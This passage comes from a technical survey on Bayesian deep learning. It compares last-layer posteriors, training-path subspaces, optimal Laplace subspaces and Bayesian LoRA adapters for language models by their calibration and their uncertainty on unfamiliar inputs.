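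Kristiadi and colleagues tested networks with ten classes, which the theorem does not cover, on noise images multiplied by 2,000. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, treating only the last layer's weights as random reduced the average confidence from 99% to 17%, while a Kronecker-factored posterior over all the layers reduced it only to 62%. But for a network trained on digits, the last-layer version remained 99.9% confident and the all-layer version fell to 56%. The comparison with temperature scaling, which divides all the class scores by one number, favoured the Bayesian methods, because Kristiadi and colleagues tuned the prior variance partly on noise images but fitted temperature scaling only to familiar images.

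The differences were small on realistic unfamiliar images. For distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, the detection score was 0.958 for the trained network, 0.961 with temperature scaling, 0.964 with a random last layer and 0.948 with the all-layer posterior. The clearest advantage of making only the last layer random was speed, since predicting the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 151 seconds for the all-layer posterior.

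Treating only the last layer as random leaves out uncertainty about the features. Suppose the earlier layers have learned only the feature x₁ + x₂. At (1, −1) that feature is zero, so the last layer's predictive variance is also zero, even though the training data may not have justified ignoring x₁ − x₂. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the extreme case, feature collapse, in which a network gives different inputs identical features, so no posterior over the last layer can tell them apart.

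Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, tried to correct this by adding information from the whole network's gradients to the last-layer calculation. They proved that the corrected variance is never smaller than the ordinary last-layer variance. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) cites similar evidence about dropout, which switches off units at random. Dropout in the last layer alone improved on the trained network but gave only part of the benefit of dropout throughout the network. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) treats as an open question whether several last layers on shared features can match an ensemble of whole networks.

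### Directions from the training path

In *Subspace Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Izmailov, Maddox and colleagues (2019) treated a few directions in weight space as random, instead of a set of weights. Starting from a trained network, they continued training at a high learning rate and saved the weights after each epoch. They then defined the subspace by the principal components of the saved weights, which are the directions in which those weights varied most. Because the subspace had so few dimensions, they could sample the posterior within it without assuming that it was Gaussian.

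They compared this subspace with random directions and with a plane containing a curve of low loss between two separately trained networks. On a toy regression problem, uncertainty hardly grew with distance from the data when they used ten random directions. It did grow with ten directions from the training path, and the plane gave the uncertainty that adapted best to the data. On CIFAR-100, the log-loss was 0.686 with random directions, 0.665 with the training path and 0.649 with the plane. Using the plane takes about three times as much computation as training one network.

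The training path probably selects steep directions. Izmailov and colleagues cite evidence that its principal components correspond to the Hessian's top eigenvectors, which local ensembles discard. The posterior is narrow in a steep direction, and at a temperature near 1 their method did no better than the trained network. They therefore raised the likelihood to the power 1/T, with T = 5,000 for the training path on images, which gives 50,000 images about as much influence as ten. The subspace determines which functions the posterior can reach, but the amount of uncertainty depends largely on a temperature chosen by cross-validation. A higher temperature also cannot restore a missing direction. In the two-weight example, the steep direction (1, 1) gives no variance at (1, −1) at any temperature.

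### The best subspace for a Laplace approximation

Faller and Martin avoided choosing between steep and flat directions by starting from the predictions. For a chosen set of inputs X, the s best directions are the columns of

$$P^*=\Sigma J_X^{\top}U_s$$

where Σ is the full Laplace covariance, J_X is the Jacobian at those inputs, and U_s contains the top s eigenvectors of the predictive covariance J_XΣJ_Xᵀ. In other words, one finds the s combinations of outputs that vary most, then the weight changes responsible for them. The new posterior reproduces that part of the predictive covariance exactly and drops the rest.

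To select directions, the practical version uses a diagonal or Kronecker-factored approximation of Σ and a sample of training inputs. On CIFAR-10, 450 directions found with the Kronecker-factored version reduced the log-loss from 0.289 to 0.259. The same number of weights chosen by SWAG variance reduced it only to 0.283, and weights chosen by diagonal Laplace variance left it unchanged. On images with impulse noise, 200 directions reduced the log-loss from 1.861 to 1.660, compared with 1.831 for SWAG-chosen weights. On ten classes from ImageNet, however, going from 50 to 100 directions raised the log-loss from 0.270 to 0.277, the same as the trained network's.

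The regression tests also confirm that diagonal Laplace variances can be badly misleading. On every regression dataset and at every subset size that Faller and Martin tried, the subset of weights with the largest variances had a predictive variance of zero. Weight subsets did slightly better than the practical directions on only one of these datasets, where 93% of the weights had almost no gradient and the rest formed a natural subset.

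These comparisons use equal numbers of directions and weights but don't match their memory use. A weight subset that used as much memory as 450 directions might have performed much better.

### Random adapters for language models

For large language models, researchers usually put the posterior on a LoRA adapter, the product BA that fine-tuning adds to a frozen weight matrix W₀. The pretrained matrix keeps its full rank, unlike the weight matrices in Toure and Stephens's low-rank networks.

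An adapter still has many flat directions. With the usual settings, an adapter for a model with 7 billion weights has 3.8 million weights. The ARC-Challenge dataset has 1,119 school science questions for training, with four answer choices each, so the rank bound implies that more than 99.8% of the adapter's directions are flat.

Three methods deal with them differently:

- Laplace-LoRA (Adam Yang and colleagues, 2024) fits a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation to the trained adapter.
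- BLoB (Yibin Wang and colleagues, 2024) learns an independent variance for every entry of A, which adds about 1.6 million numbers to the 7-billion-weight model.
- ScalaBL uses W₀ + B diag(s) A and makes only the short vector s random.

*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) introduced ScalaBL. Each layer has eight random numbers, each of which strengthens or weakens one component of the learned change. A model with 7 billion weights has 456 of these numbers, each with its own mean and variance. On ARC-Challenge, the calibration error of this model was 0.101 with an ordinary adapter, 0.050 with ScalaBL and 0.040 with BLoB, while accuracy hardly changed. An ensemble of three adapters also had an error of 0.101. In a model with 32 billion weights, where ScalaBL has 1,032 random numbers, the ensemble had a slightly lower error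 on the same data, at 0.049 compared with 0.050 for ScalaBL and 0.051 for BLoB.

*BaLoRA* (2026) makes only A random and adds more noise to larger weights. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) added about 420,000 parameters and cut calibration error by up to 84% in models with 7 to 30 billion weights.

However, it is easy to greatly reduce the calibration error of an overconfident adapter. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) added temperature scaling to the comparison. The table gives calibration errors for an 8-billion-weight model on ARC-Challenge and on Winogrande, a common-sense test with two possible answers per question.

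| Method | ARC-Challenge | Winogrande, 640 training questions | Winogrande, 10,234 training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0.079 | 0.227 | 0.053 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.028 | 0.126 | 0.058 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 0.065 | 0.198 | 0.052 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.429 | 0.189 | 0.023 |
| BLoB | 0.030 | 0.108 | 0.035 |
| ScalaBL | 0.036 | 0.125 | 0.023 |

On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling, which fits one number after training, calibrated the model as well as the best posteriors did. Temperature scaling contains no information about the weights, so good calibration on familiar questions is weak evidence that a method has found the right directions to treat as random. The Winogrande columns are harder to judge. Temperature scaling used a validation set of 30,164 questions there, which someone with only 640 training questions would not have. Yet with the larger training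 set it made calibration slightly worse, which should not happen if the validation and test questions are alike. They may not be alike, because the validation questions came from Winogrande's largest training set.

Laplace-LoRA's calibration error of 0.429 on ARC-Challenge must come from underconfidence, because with 88% accuracy it could be overconfident by at most 0.12. A prior variance too large for the millions of flat directions would have this effect, although Samplawski and colleagues did not test that explanation.

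The case for random adapters is stronger when a task requires detecting where the model is unreliable. Ordinary adapters still gave confident wrong predictions when heavy noise was added to medical images, while the predictions of BLoB, ScalaBL and Laplace-LoRA became much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive. In active learning on a task that matches graphs to formulas, all the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had a better log-likelihood than the methods without a posterior, and ScalaBL did especially well. Samplawski and colleagues concluded that temperature scaling is simpler when calibration is the only goal, and that Bayesian adapters help most when the base model has little knowledge of the task and training data are scarce.

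### Comparing the criteria

A small example shows how most of the criteria differ. It adds a third weight to the two-weight example, so that f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, and has a single observation at (1, 1, 0). The weight w₃ then behaves like the outgoing weight of an inactive neuron. The table gives the predictive variance when only the selected weights or directions are random.

| Random part | At (1, 1, 0), the training input | At (1, −1, 0) | At (0, 0, 1) |
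|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.00995 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight with the largest variance, w₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight with the largest Jacobian entry in training, w₁ or w₂ | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| Steepest direction, (1, 1, 0) | 0.00995 | 0 | 0 |
| Both kernel directions | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| One weight at random, on average | 0.0066 | 0.0066 | 0.33 |

Faller and Martin's formula can give several of these answers, depending on the inputs. It selects the steepest direction for the training input alone, w₃ for (0, 0, 1), and the kernel for all three inputs and two directions.

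In regression with linearised predictions, every criterion preserves the fit to the training data because the mean prediction stays the same. When the sampled weights are used in the original network, the fit depends on the criterion. Steps in the kernel preserve the training outputs only to first order, while the training path at least passes through networks that fit well. The next table summarises the experiments on the other two properties.

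| What is random | Calibration on familiar inputs | Uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights with the largest variances | Unchanged with diagonal Laplace, better with SWAG variances | Little with diagonal Laplace; much better scores on distorted images with SWAG and 42,438 weights |
| Weights or directions with the largest effect on predictions | Usually better | Better on corrupted images |
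| Particular layers | Better or worse, depending on the layer and the inference method | Limited confidence far away for a random last layer, but blind to lost features |
| Steepest directions | Better after strong tempering | Grew away from the data in a toy regression |
| Kernel directions | Almost unchanged | Slightly the best on celebrity faces |
| Random weights or directions | Slightly better at most | Little in most tests |

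Selecting weights or directions by their effect on predictions has the most direct support. It beat selection by variance in Raha and colleagues' test on weights and Faller and Martin's test on directions. Selection by SWAG variance beat randomly chosen weights on ResNet-18 but lost to treating the input and output layers as random in Sharma and colleagues' test. Directions from the training path beat random directions, but only with tempering. Randomly chosen weights beat subnetwork inference on Linhard and Filippone's small classification tasks, where the priors also differed.

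The closest comparison for the kernel is the test on celebrity faces, where the projected posterior barely beat linearised Laplace. The projected posterior's larger lead over last-layer Laplace in other tests may come from linearised predictions. Faller and Martin's main experiments did not include kernel directions or a random last layer. Adding both, with linearised predictions and equal memory for every method, would test the criteria more fairly than existing comparisons do.
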